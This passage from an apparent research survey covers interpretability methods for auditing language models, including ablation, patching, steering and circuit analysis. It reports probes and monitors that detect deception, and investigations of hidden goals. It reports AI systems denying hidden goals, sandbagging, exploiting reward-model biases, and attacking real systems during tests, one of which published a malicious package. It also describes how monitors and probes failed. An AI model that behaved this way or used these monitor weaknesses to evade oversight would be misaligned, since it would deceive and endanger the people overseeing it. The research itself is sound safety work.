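| None | Answers questions about reward models correctly | Over 90% | Over 90% | 96% |
| "Reward" removed | Answers questions about reward models correctly | Under 60% | Under 60% | 41% |
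| None | Adds chocolate | 50–70% | 50–70% | 61% |
| "Reward" removed | Adds chocolate | 50–70% | Under 30% | 22% |
| Random direction removed, equal size | Adds chocolate | 50–70% | 50–70% | 58% |
| "Reward" added where it was weak | Adds chocolate (14% before) | Under 20% | Over 40% | 31% |
| None | Includes cinnamon despite the readers | Under 20% | Over 50% | 57% |
| "Readers" and "reward" swapped in the note | Includes cinnamon | Over 50% | Under 20% | 16% |

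Removing "reward" hardly affected the model's arithmetic, which went from 98% to 97% correct, or its ability to continue an article about reward models. The text remained coherent.

The model did much worse on questions about reward models after the ablation, as both explanations predicted. An auditor who asked only those questions would have shown that the model uses the state, but not whether the model has the goal. The recipes are more informative. The model added chocolate 36 percentage points less often when the auditor removed "reward" than when the auditor removed a random direction. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for this difference is 27 to 45 points.

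The fall in cinnamon use after the swap also fits the goal explanation, but the swap might just have stopped the model from using the note. The auditor therefore repeats the test with a note stating that readers favour cinnamon and the reward model gives it low scores. This time the swap raises cinnamon use from 13% to 54%. General damage from the swap could explain either change alone, but it is a poor explanation for both.

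Adding "reward" where it was weak had a smaller effect than the goal explanation predicted, so the auditor cannot conclude that the state is sufficient. In a clamping test, the auditor adds "reward" but holds the "bias" coordinate at its original value. The model then adds chocolate in 17% of recipes, compared with 31% without the clamp, so most of the effect of adding "reward" passes through "bias".

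The auditor can conclude that, on these recipe requests, the model uses the "reward" state to choose ingredients and puts the reward model's apparent preferences ahead of the readers'. This supports the goal explanation over the knowledge explanation. But the ablated model still adds chocolate in 22% of recipes, compared with 5% for a similar model without the suspect training. The ablation may have been incomplete, or the model may also have a separate habit of adding chocolate. The tests also don't show whether the state affects the model's behaviour outside recipes.

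If the model had kept adding chocolate at the original rate but failed questions about reward models, the knowledge explanation would have fitted better, and the auditor would have had to look for another cause of the chocolate. If neither outcome had changed, the ablation would have failed its positive control, and the auditor could not have chosen between the explanations.

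## Where intervention results are themselves ambiguous

An intervention shows the auditor how the model responded to a change. Two different mechanisms can produce the same response, just as two different models can give the same answers.

### A fixed set of interventions as a readout

Suppose an auditor always runs the same set of interventions, I, on a model M and records the response to each. Call this record the response profile, R_I(M). Any score based only on the profile has the form

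score(M) = g(R_I(M))

where g is the rule that turns the profile into a number. If two models have the same profile, they get the same score, whatever g is.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem about detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer, for example by editing a step of the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The theorem is true almost by definition, but it means that neither a more powerful classifier nor more runs of the same interventions can separate two models that respond to them identically. The auditor needs a different intervention or another kind of measurement.

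*Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) states that, in general, a set of interventions identifies the true model uniquely only if, for every pair of candidate models, at least one intervention makes them respond differently. Whether two models respond differently depends on what the auditor measures as well as on the interventions. In Belay's arithmetic network, for example, changing z₂ from 4 to 12 altered z₃ but not the answer.

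An auditor may be able to predict how a system responds to interventions without identifying a unique model. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* describes a procedure for doing this for every allowed intervention up to a chosen cost. The procedure starts with a set of candidate models, runs an intervention for which their predictions differ, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It repeats these steps until no allowed intervention separates the remaining candidates. If the true model was in the original set, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the system's response to any allowed intervention within the cost limit.

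The test used networks that take three handwritten digits as input. One digit determines whether the network should use the left or the right of the other two, and the network must classify whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the images available to the auditor, high digits were close to red and low ones close to green, so a network could rely on either shape or colour. Networks that relied on colour had perfect accuracy on these images. The procedure certified each network's behaviour by recolouring and swapping digits, using an average of 13.6 edits per image. Every certificate was correct when the true model was among the candidates.

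Three other networks broke that condition. Each had a unit that seemed to represent the pointer digit but was not used to compute the output. Every candidate model wrongly predicted that changing this unit would affect the output, and because their predictions were the same, nothing in the procedure called for testing it. When the procedure could intervene inside the network at the higher of two resource limits, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these false certificates.

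So an auditor who tests only where the explanations disagree can miss an error that they share. A few random interventions guard against this, but rare errors need more of them. To have a 1 − β chance of finding an error that affects a fraction ρ of interventions, the auditor needs about

ln(1/β) / ρ

random tests. For an error that affects 5% of interventions, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 60.

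### Redundancy and self-repair

Auditors commonly ablate one component at a time, but this method handles redundancy badly. In the toy model y = max(a, b), which outputs 1 if either variable is 1, the output at (1, 1) changes only if the auditor ablates both variables.

The table compares this model with one that needs both variables and one that uses neither. The model that uses neither reads another variable, c, which equals a and b on every natural input.

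| Intervention | y = max(a, b) | y = min(a, b) | y = c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables 1, set a to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All variables 1, set b to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All variables 1, set a and b to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All variables 0, set a to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one model outputs max(a, b) and another outputs c. When a and b are both present with equal values, removing either one alone changes neither model's output, so an auditor who ran only these single ablations might wrongly conclude that the first model ignores a. Inserting a where both a and b are absent does change the first model's output. If removing a state has no effect but inserting it does, the auditor should suspect that another state acts as a backup.

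Finding the backup by ablation can require testing many combinations of heads. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Language models contain parallel routes to the same answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer at once, each drawing on a different part of the text. Other backups respond only when something fails. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) recounts two earlier findings of such self-repair. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that took over when the usual ones were ablated, and McGrath and colleagues found later layers compensating for ablated layers, which they called the Hydra effect.

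A small model shows how self-repair distorts a measurement. Let

y = a + r, where r = 0.7(1 − a)

When a = 1, the backup r is 0 and the output y is 1, so a supplies the whole output. Setting a to 0 raises r to 0.7, so y falls only to 0.7 and a appears responsible for just 30% of the output. If the auditor also clamps r at 0, y falls to 0.

Both measurements are useful. The clamped result shows how much a contributed to the original run. The unclamped result shows how much would change if a developer removed a from the model, so it is the relevant one for removing a dangerous behaviour.

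### Replacement values and unnatural states

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the original state. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 MLP neurons with large effects. The outcome measure was the model's margin, its score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one.

Zeroing the 12 selected neurons reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But resampling the selected neurons, by replacing their values with those from other capital questions, also had almost no effect.

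The neurons' activations barely varied from one question to another. Their typical magnitude was 2.53, and they typically differed from their averages by only 0.12. Zeroing an activation removes both its constant part and the part that depends on the question, while resampling changes only the second part. The model therefore seems to need the constant part, but there is no evidence that these neurons carry information about a particular capital.

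An auditor who used only zero ablation could easily have thought that the neurons contributed to the margin, because they passed the random control and zeroing them reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But zero is far outside the neurons' usual range, so part of the effect might come from putting the model in a state it doesn't normally encounter.

Auditors cannot avoid unnatural states altogether. In the toy model where a always equals b, changing only one of them creates a combination that no natural input produces. An effect in such a state shows a real dependence, but that dependence may not matter in normal use.

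Resampling keeps each component within its normal range, but it can still combine values that never occur together.

### Subspace patching and dormant pathways

Patching only part of an activation creates a further ambiguity. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can have the expected effect by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal runs.

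A model with three internal numbers illustrates the problem. For an input x, let its state be (r, s, t), with

r = x, s = 0, t = x, and y = t + 2s

The number r contains x but does not affect the output. The number s could affect the output but is always 0 in normal runs. Only t normally carries x to the output.

An auditor starts from a run with x = 0, whose state is (0, 0, 0), and takes a donor state from a run with x = 1, which is (1, 0, 1). They patch along the direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The donor's component along u is 1/√2, so the patched state is

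(0, 0, 0) + (1/√2)u = (½, ½, 0)

The output is now 0 + 2 × ½ = 1, the same as if x had been 1, but t has not changed. The patch has instead moved information from the unused r to the dormant s, so it only looks as though u carries x to the output.

Ablation gives the same false impression. In the run with x = 1, removing the component along u changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (½, −½, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The direction u therefore passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Patching r and s separately reveals the mistake, because neither patch has any effect. Clamping s at 0 while patching along u also reveals it, because the effect disappears.

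Makelov and colleagues ask what further evidence is needed to show that a patched subspace is faithful to the model's normal computation. They do not conclude that subspace patching is unsuitable for interpretability.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues defended a method that searches for subspaces corresponding to the variables of a proposed algorithm. One of their arguments, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues summarise it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), is that an explanation can still be useful if it predicts and controls the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once researchers state what the explanation is for.

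Patching along u controls the output, which is enough for an engineer who only wants that control. An auditor who wants to know why the model took an action needs more, because in the example u played no part in producing the original output.

### Why steering vectors are not unique

Many steering vectors can have the same effect. Let o(h) be the model's output scores when a chosen layer has activation h. For a small steering strength α,

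o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to h. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding one of these to v gives

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. If the activation has d dimensions and J has rank k, the null space has d − k dimensions. Whenever k is less than d, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v in this sense.

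Steering vectors that have the same effect on the output can point in very different directions. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, so its Jacobian is J = (1, 1). Steering by α along (1, 0) raises the output by α, and so does steering by α along the perpendicular direction (0, 1). The difference between the two directions, (1, −1), lies in the null space of J, so adding any multiple of it leaves the output unchanged.

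*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this derivation to argue that outputs cannot identify a unique steering vector. To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour in a Qwen model and a Llama model. They report that the perturbed vectors retained 95–100% of the original steering effect. Style scores for the original and perturbed vectors differed by an average of about 0.1 standard deviations.

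The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems from these figures. The 95–100% range matches the results for random perpendicular vectors used without the original steering vector. If a random direction appears to make text as formal as a vector built for formality, the formality score may be unable to show a difference between them. The scores were based on characteristic words and sentence length, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that some results were near the top of the scale.

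They also did not measure the null space or choose their perturbations from it. The perturbations changed the model's output scores, and the most likely next token changed in 4–19% of cases, so those vectors were not exactly equivalent, regardless of the style scores.

The derivation is correct, but it covers only small changes on a given prompt. A model with 4,000-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a 50,000 × 4,000 Jacobian. If this matrix has rank 4,000, which is possible, its null space contains only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions nevertheless have very little effect. If so, the equivalence is approximate and may fail at higher steering strengths. For a smooth model, the leading error in the approximation grows with the square of the steering strength α, so doubling α roughly quadruples the error.

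The Jacobian also changes with the prompt. If it is (1, 1) on one prompt and (1, 2) on another, steering along (0, 1) has the same effect as steering along (1, 0) on the first prompt, but twice the effect on the second. For two vectors to be equivalent on every prompt, their difference must lie in the null space of every Jacobian. Each new prompt either shrinks the set of such differences or leaves it unchanged.

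In further tests with prompts such as emails, medical topics and ethical dilemmas, the average difference between original and perturbed vectors was 0.35 standard deviations, and the largest was 0.63. Varying the prompts and the steering strength can therefore distinguish vectors that look equivalent in a narrow test. Until an auditor has varied both, successful steering is poor evidence that the chosen vector is the model's own direction for a concept.

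### Counting the explanations that pass a test

In a small enough network, researchers can list every explanation that passes a test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for circuits that could compute XOR on their own and for places where the network might implement a proposed algorithm.

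| What they counted | Requirement | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit gives the right answers with everything else removed | 85 |
| Interpretations of the circuits | Each neuron's activations fit the logic gate assigned to it | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Locations for two proposed algorithms | Patching in a state from another run changes the output as the algorithm predicts | 159 |

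Both proposed algorithms passed the patching test perfectly at many locations. The much larger number of interpretations did not come from patching. Some arise because an analyst can divide a neuron's activations into 0 and 1 at several thresholds. In another network, a single neuron could represent "A implies B" with one threshold and "not A" with another.

The patching test was also limited by the task. XOR has only four inputs, so each variable can be tested on just 16 pairs of original and donor inputs. More demanding tasks might rule out more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to four.

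As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations that passed the patching test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such location. Passing a patching test perfectly therefore does not guarantee a unique explanation, but these counts do not show how many explanations would pass such a test in a language model.

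Yavuz tested pretrained models on questions that required an intermediate answer, and limited the search to 12 neurons, which have 4,096 possible subsets. For example, the model had to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar.

Replacing the values of the 12 neurons with those from a question about the main character made the model prefer "Simba". Similar patches made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching random neurons never had this effect.

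The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, and on some other questions a single neuron was enough in Llama or Gemma. In cases where the full group worked, Yavuz looked for two non-overlapping subsets that each changed the preferred answer. Such subsets existed in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects mostly added together, and the preferred answer changed whenever their sum exceeded the original margin. A group with more than twice the required effect may therefore split into two parts that are each sufficient, even if both normally contribute to the same sum. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a small margin and only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger margins after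 seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs another test.

Patching also caused some general disruption. The original margin fell by a median of 85–92% even when the new values came from an unrelated two-step question, so the group's effect is only partly specific to the intermediate answer.

### Interchangeable and conflicting circuits

When a search finds several circuits for one behaviour, they may be different samples of the same mechanism, or the results may depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Two studies of language models support different explanations.

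Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then "A B C", and must predict D. They searched for circuits separately on inputs with rare tokens and inputs with common ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used a different task, completing sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. It kept the model and task fixed but varied the search method, the type of ablation, the measure of success and other settings.

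| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Circuits compared | 75 | 7,561, of which 3,218 were distinct |
| Shared connections, as a share of all connections in either circuit | 37–79% on average, depending on the model | 4% for the median pair |
| Functional comparison | Circuits mostly transferred to other token frequencies | Agreement on individual examples was barely above chance |

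Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found only for one token frequency to those shared by all conditions. This raised accuracy at other frequencies by 81–97% as much as at the original one. In the four larger models, connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The same method also detected circuits that differed in function as well as structure in six small transformers that had learned two separate rules.

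Transfer was sometimes only partial. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common ones, while circuits found with common tokens were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the larger size of the circuits found with rarer tokens.

Mahale compared which examples each pair of circuits got right. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, but their overall accuracies alone would produce agreement on about 59.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore

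κ = (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

Mahale also used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about how the model worked, and 73.2% of pairs of circuits produced different statements. The most common statement was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and the next most common was that it came mainly from late layers. Part of the disagreement came from the circuits' sizes, but 27.1% of pairs still produced different statements when Mahale held size fixed and left it out of the statements.

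Mahale argues that the low kappa contradicts the idea that circuits are interchangeable. However, about a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. Circuits that barely perform a task can disagree without being alternative mechanisms for it. At the other end of the range, circuits were about 95% accurate and agreed on about 92% of examples. Their kappa was low because their few errors fell on different examples. These circuits may be interchangeable for explaining typical behaviour, but not for predicting which inputs will cause a failure.

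The studies are less contradictory than they seem. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used one search method and selected settings that produced reasonably accurate circuits, while Mahale included many more methods and much poorer circuits. Circuits found by similar methods may reflect the same mechanism even if those found by different methods do not.

A circuit's accuracy also depends on how the researcher tests it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from a selected component, including ones the search had rejected, could raise a circuit's accuracy by 85 percentage points. An auditor comparing circuits should keep only the connections each circuit includes.

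Mahale proposes that auditors declare a range of defensible settings and report the share that supports the most common conclusion. In the study, that share was 41.1%, below the 80% required by even the most lenient standard. In the invented "reward" audit, the auditor could apply the same rule by repeating the ablation with zero, average and resampled values, and with several ways of finding the direction, then reporting how many of these tests supported the goal explanation.

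## When prediction is enough and when an audit needs causal evidence

Interventions take time, require access to a model's internals and can give ambiguous results. Whether an auditor needs them depends on how the auditor will use a reading. Prediction is enough for a monitor that only has to pick the right transcripts for human review. An auditor who reports why a model attacked a company is making a claim about causes, which requires causal evidence.

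### The case for prediction

A falling barometer predicts storms without causing them, and forecasters find it useful all the same. An alarm on a language model can work in the same way. Suppose that a fraction π of transcripts are harmful. The alarm flags a fraction r of the harmful ones (its recall) and a fraction f of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The share of flagged transcripts that are harmful is then

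precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This formula does not include the signal's causal role. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, an alarm with r = 78% and f = 1% has a precision of about 7%. Reviewers would read about 14 flagged transcripts for each harmful one they found, compared with 1,000 if they read at random.

Those two rates come from a monitor that Anthropic already uses, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, and both could miss the same cases. But the monitor has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other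 methods had missed, and its value for detecting misuse does not depend on which internal states produce the assessments.

Requiring the signal a probe reads to have a causal role could make an alarm worse, because it would rule out a probe that detects lies from a leftover copy of the truth. The probe in Jayabahu's experiment may have worked this way.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and towards solving particular safety problems, measuring progress by empirical results. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies a similar standard to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. The company, which sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies the cheating and built probes to detect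 it in real time.

### The FIBS probes

The best evidence for the practical view comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. This definition does not require an intention to deceive, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading.

Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a knowing falsehood. For about three quarters of the transcripts, the researchers took material from existing datasets and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Replying "No" after an honest answer is a falsehood, as is replying "Yes" after a deceptive one. The transcript therefore determines the label, so the researchers could use the same data to train probes for many models. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.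 The other transcripts include deception games, pressure to lie and false accounts of what a tool had returned. Most of the transcripts are artificial, and few contain any reasoning.

The researchers compared four designs. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens in the last exchange.

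The researchers first tested the probes as monitors of AI agents in two sets of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent had a legitimate task, and in some runs it was also told to carry out a hidden side task. After every tool call, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The harmless examples included steps from before the agent began its side task, so a probe that merely detected the secret instruction would have raised false alarms.

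The strongest probes ranked a random side-task step above a random harmless one 98.7% of the time in SHADE-Arena and 98.0% in BashArena. The best language-model monitors, which read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap was larger at a strict 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor built on another large model, Kimi K3. The probes also took far less compute to run.

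These results may slightly overstate the probes' performance. The researchers set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test, so a threshold chosen in advance could produce more false alarms in use. On BashArena, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused too many false positives in long runs. The comparison also leaves out monitors that read the agent's reasoning, which can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded these monitors because they expect written reasoning to become less informative in future models.

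In three further tests, nobody could identify the falsehoods from the transcript alone:

| Test | What separated false answers from honest ones | How often the probes ranked a false answer above an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| A hint leads the model to change its answer to a multiple-choice question | Whether the answer matched the one the model gave in all 10 neutral runs | Nearly always, for the axial probe on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters |
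| Models developed in China answer politically sensitive questions | Ratings by a model from another country's developer | At least 98% for all four designs, except on the smallest model |
| Eight model organisms deny having a particular hidden goal | Whether training had given the model that goal | 90.4–99.7% for five organisms, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for one |

In one comparison from the test of hidden goals, two model organisms denied having a particular goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth. The lie could not be identified from their answers alone, but the axial probe, a richer readout, separated the two sets of denials with 99.5% ranking accuracy.

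However, a much simpler readout did about as well across the eight organisms. It compared the model's probabilities of admitting and denying that it had lied. Its median ranking accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the axial probe.

The organism with the 63% score had learned to underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not have believed it had this goal when they asked. When they put an example of the behaviour in the organism's context, the probe's accuracy rose to 93%. That supports their explanation, but it also means the probe worked best when the context already showed the behaviour.

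### The case for causal evidence

A correlated signal is useful only while the correlation lasts. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a case where changing the system prompt broke it. They trained one of the eight organisms to steer enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free-tier customers. The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate when the prompt described an enterprise customer. With a free-tier customer in the prompt, the probe caught 2% of the denials at the same false-positive rate, no better than flagging answers at random.

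The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free-tier customers, one that does not "believe" it has a hidden goal. If so, the probe was right about the persona's belief. But an auditor who posed as a free-tier customer would still have missed what the model does to enterprise customers.

Training can also break the correlation between a signal and lying. If the signal is only a by-product of lying, a developer who penalises it may remove it without stopping the lying. Cundy and Gleave reported in 2025 that training with lie detectors can lead to either honesty or evasion. Removing a state that lying depends on should make the model lie less, unless another mechanism takes over.

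The case for requiring causal evidence is strongest for claims about why a model acted. A state that predicts an attack may cause it, result from the decision to attack, or share a cause with the attack, and each possibility calls for a different remedy.

The argument from robustness is weaker, because causal findings can also fail to transfer. When Sadeghi and Becker moved directions from one model to another, steering usually lost a larger share of its effect than probing did of its accuracy. So a developer who wants an alarm that still works after the next update cannot assume that a causally tested direction will do better, and has to measure whether it does.

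### Flagging transcripts for review

Predictive evidence is enough for review if it comes from conditions like those in which the monitor will run. A developer needs to know the monitor's recall on recent transcripts from the same model, at a false-positive rate that reviewers can handle. The developer should measure recall again after any change to the model or its tasks. Causal tests can suggest where an alarm might fail, but they do not replace this measurement.

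A monitoring system needs more than benchmark accuracy to work. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer to test separate claims, including that its monitors cover every internal deployment, would detect a rogue deployment, and can be trusted.

Anthropic found one weakness when it investigated four incidents, separate from the one at UK AISI, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later ran its monitors on the transcripts. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but new monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning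 led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that its interpretability team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has shifted much of its effort from fully explaining networks to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey expects reading a model's outputs and reasoning to become less effective, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

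Using readouts as one of several layers of monitoring is consistent with the evidence. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, and other monitors may catch what a readout misses. The UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques remain poorly understood.

### Finding a behaviour and establishing its mechanism

In AuditBench, the benchmark of hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. It could write up to 25,000 tokens before submitting ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the true behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

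White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal states, helped with one class of targets, models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and then received supervised training not to confess. Success averaged 46.9% across five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations and received the same training against confession. They lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO, a stronger method that penalises confessions directly.

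Intervening on a model's internals can produce worse evidence than talking to the model. The three best tools overall, with success rates of 51.6% to 58.0%, did not access the models' internals. Each used a helper model to generate varied inputs for the target. Steering towards honesty, a white-box tool, cut overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. Steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

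Newer tools may do better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave automated investigators the prose descriptions of activations mentioned earlier. The investigators outperformed baselines on another auditing benchmark and could succeed without the target model's training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that individual neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

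An investigator can identify a model's behaviour without knowing how the model produces it. One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It then confirmed its suspicion from the model's answers. The features helped the investigator choose what to ask, whether or not the model used them to form its opinions.

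An earlier Anthropic exercise separated finding a behaviour from explaining it. Four teams investigated the model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models. The teams first did an open-ended search, and then Anthropic gave each team one of the model's 52 odd behaviours and asked for its root cause. A team could find a behaviour by noticing chocolate in the model's recipes, but to explain it, the team would also have to connect the chocolate to what the model had learned about reward models.

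### Explaining an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets in the PyPI incident because it believed they were part of a simulation. Statements to that effect appeared repeatedly in its reasoning. Anthropic later revised this account as its evidence improved, concluding that it should not have made such a strong claim about the model's beliefs from those statements alone.

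To test that explanation, researchers edited the transcript and let the model continue. At one point before the upload, they added evidence that the environment was real. Mythos 5 then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45%. Its stated view of the environment therefore had little influence on what it did next.

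When the researchers gave the model stronger evidence, by inserting a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, it never continued with its original route to the upload. Reminders about which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of runs when they came last, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue a course of action just because it had already started it.

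A similar attack by Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have had a different cause. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The same alarm could reasonably cover both attacks, but a developer trying to prevent another one would need to know what caused each one.

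Editing a transcript changes the input, so these experiments show which parts of the context affected the model's actions, but not which internal states were involved. Anthropic also read the model's activations with two tools and found only weak evidence that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state warranted. To show that a particular state caused the attack, the researchers would have to change that state and use controls like those described earlier.

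The investigation also did not find a single cause in training. Transcripts from reinforcement learning contained similar biased reasoning, but it did not become more common during training. An incident report may therefore have good evidence about the context, weak evidence about internal states and no settled account of how training produced the behaviour, so it should state the confidence in each separately.

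### Certifying that a model lacks a hidden goal

One convincing case can show that a model has a hidden goal, but to show that it has none, an auditor would have to rule out every hidden goal, including those active only in situations nobody has tested. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*, is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that failure to do so "tells us little".

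How much a clean result tells an auditor depends on how likely the test was to detect the goal. If π is the probability of a hidden goal before the test, the probability after a clean result is

π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

Suppose that π is 10% and the auditor uses a probe like the one for the Bird Labs model. With the enterprise prompt, where r is 94% and f is 2%, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.7%. With the free-tier prompt, where r and f are both 2%, the probability stays at 10%. An auditor who considers the two values of r equally likely should put the probability at about 5.6% after a clean result. For a goal that nobody has imagined, the auditor doesn't know r. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model about a specific goal, which an auditor would first have to guess.

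An unsuccessful investigation can be just as uninformative. On the hardest class of AuditBench models, investigators succeeded in 22.2% of runs on average. If they never reported an absent behaviour, a failed run would lower the probability that a model has the behaviour only from 10% to about 8%.

Interventions do not solve this problem, because ablating every suspicious state leaves the unsuspected ones in place. But they can show that a clean result deserves less trust. For example, ablating words associated with recognising a test led Sonnet 4.5 to attempt blackmail. Shone and Dunlap found a related problem with "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model's failure to answer was poor evidence that the knowledge was gone.

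Developers argue that hidden goals are improbable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of the actual training and an alignment assessment. Each source of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them.

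Combining different kinds of evidence works best if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model's ability to recognise tests could undermine both the assessment of that model and the reassuring record of earlier models. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations unexpectedly common evaluation awareness and context-specific misalignment that may be harder to find than expected. The second limitation matters in practice, because Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the PyPI incident.

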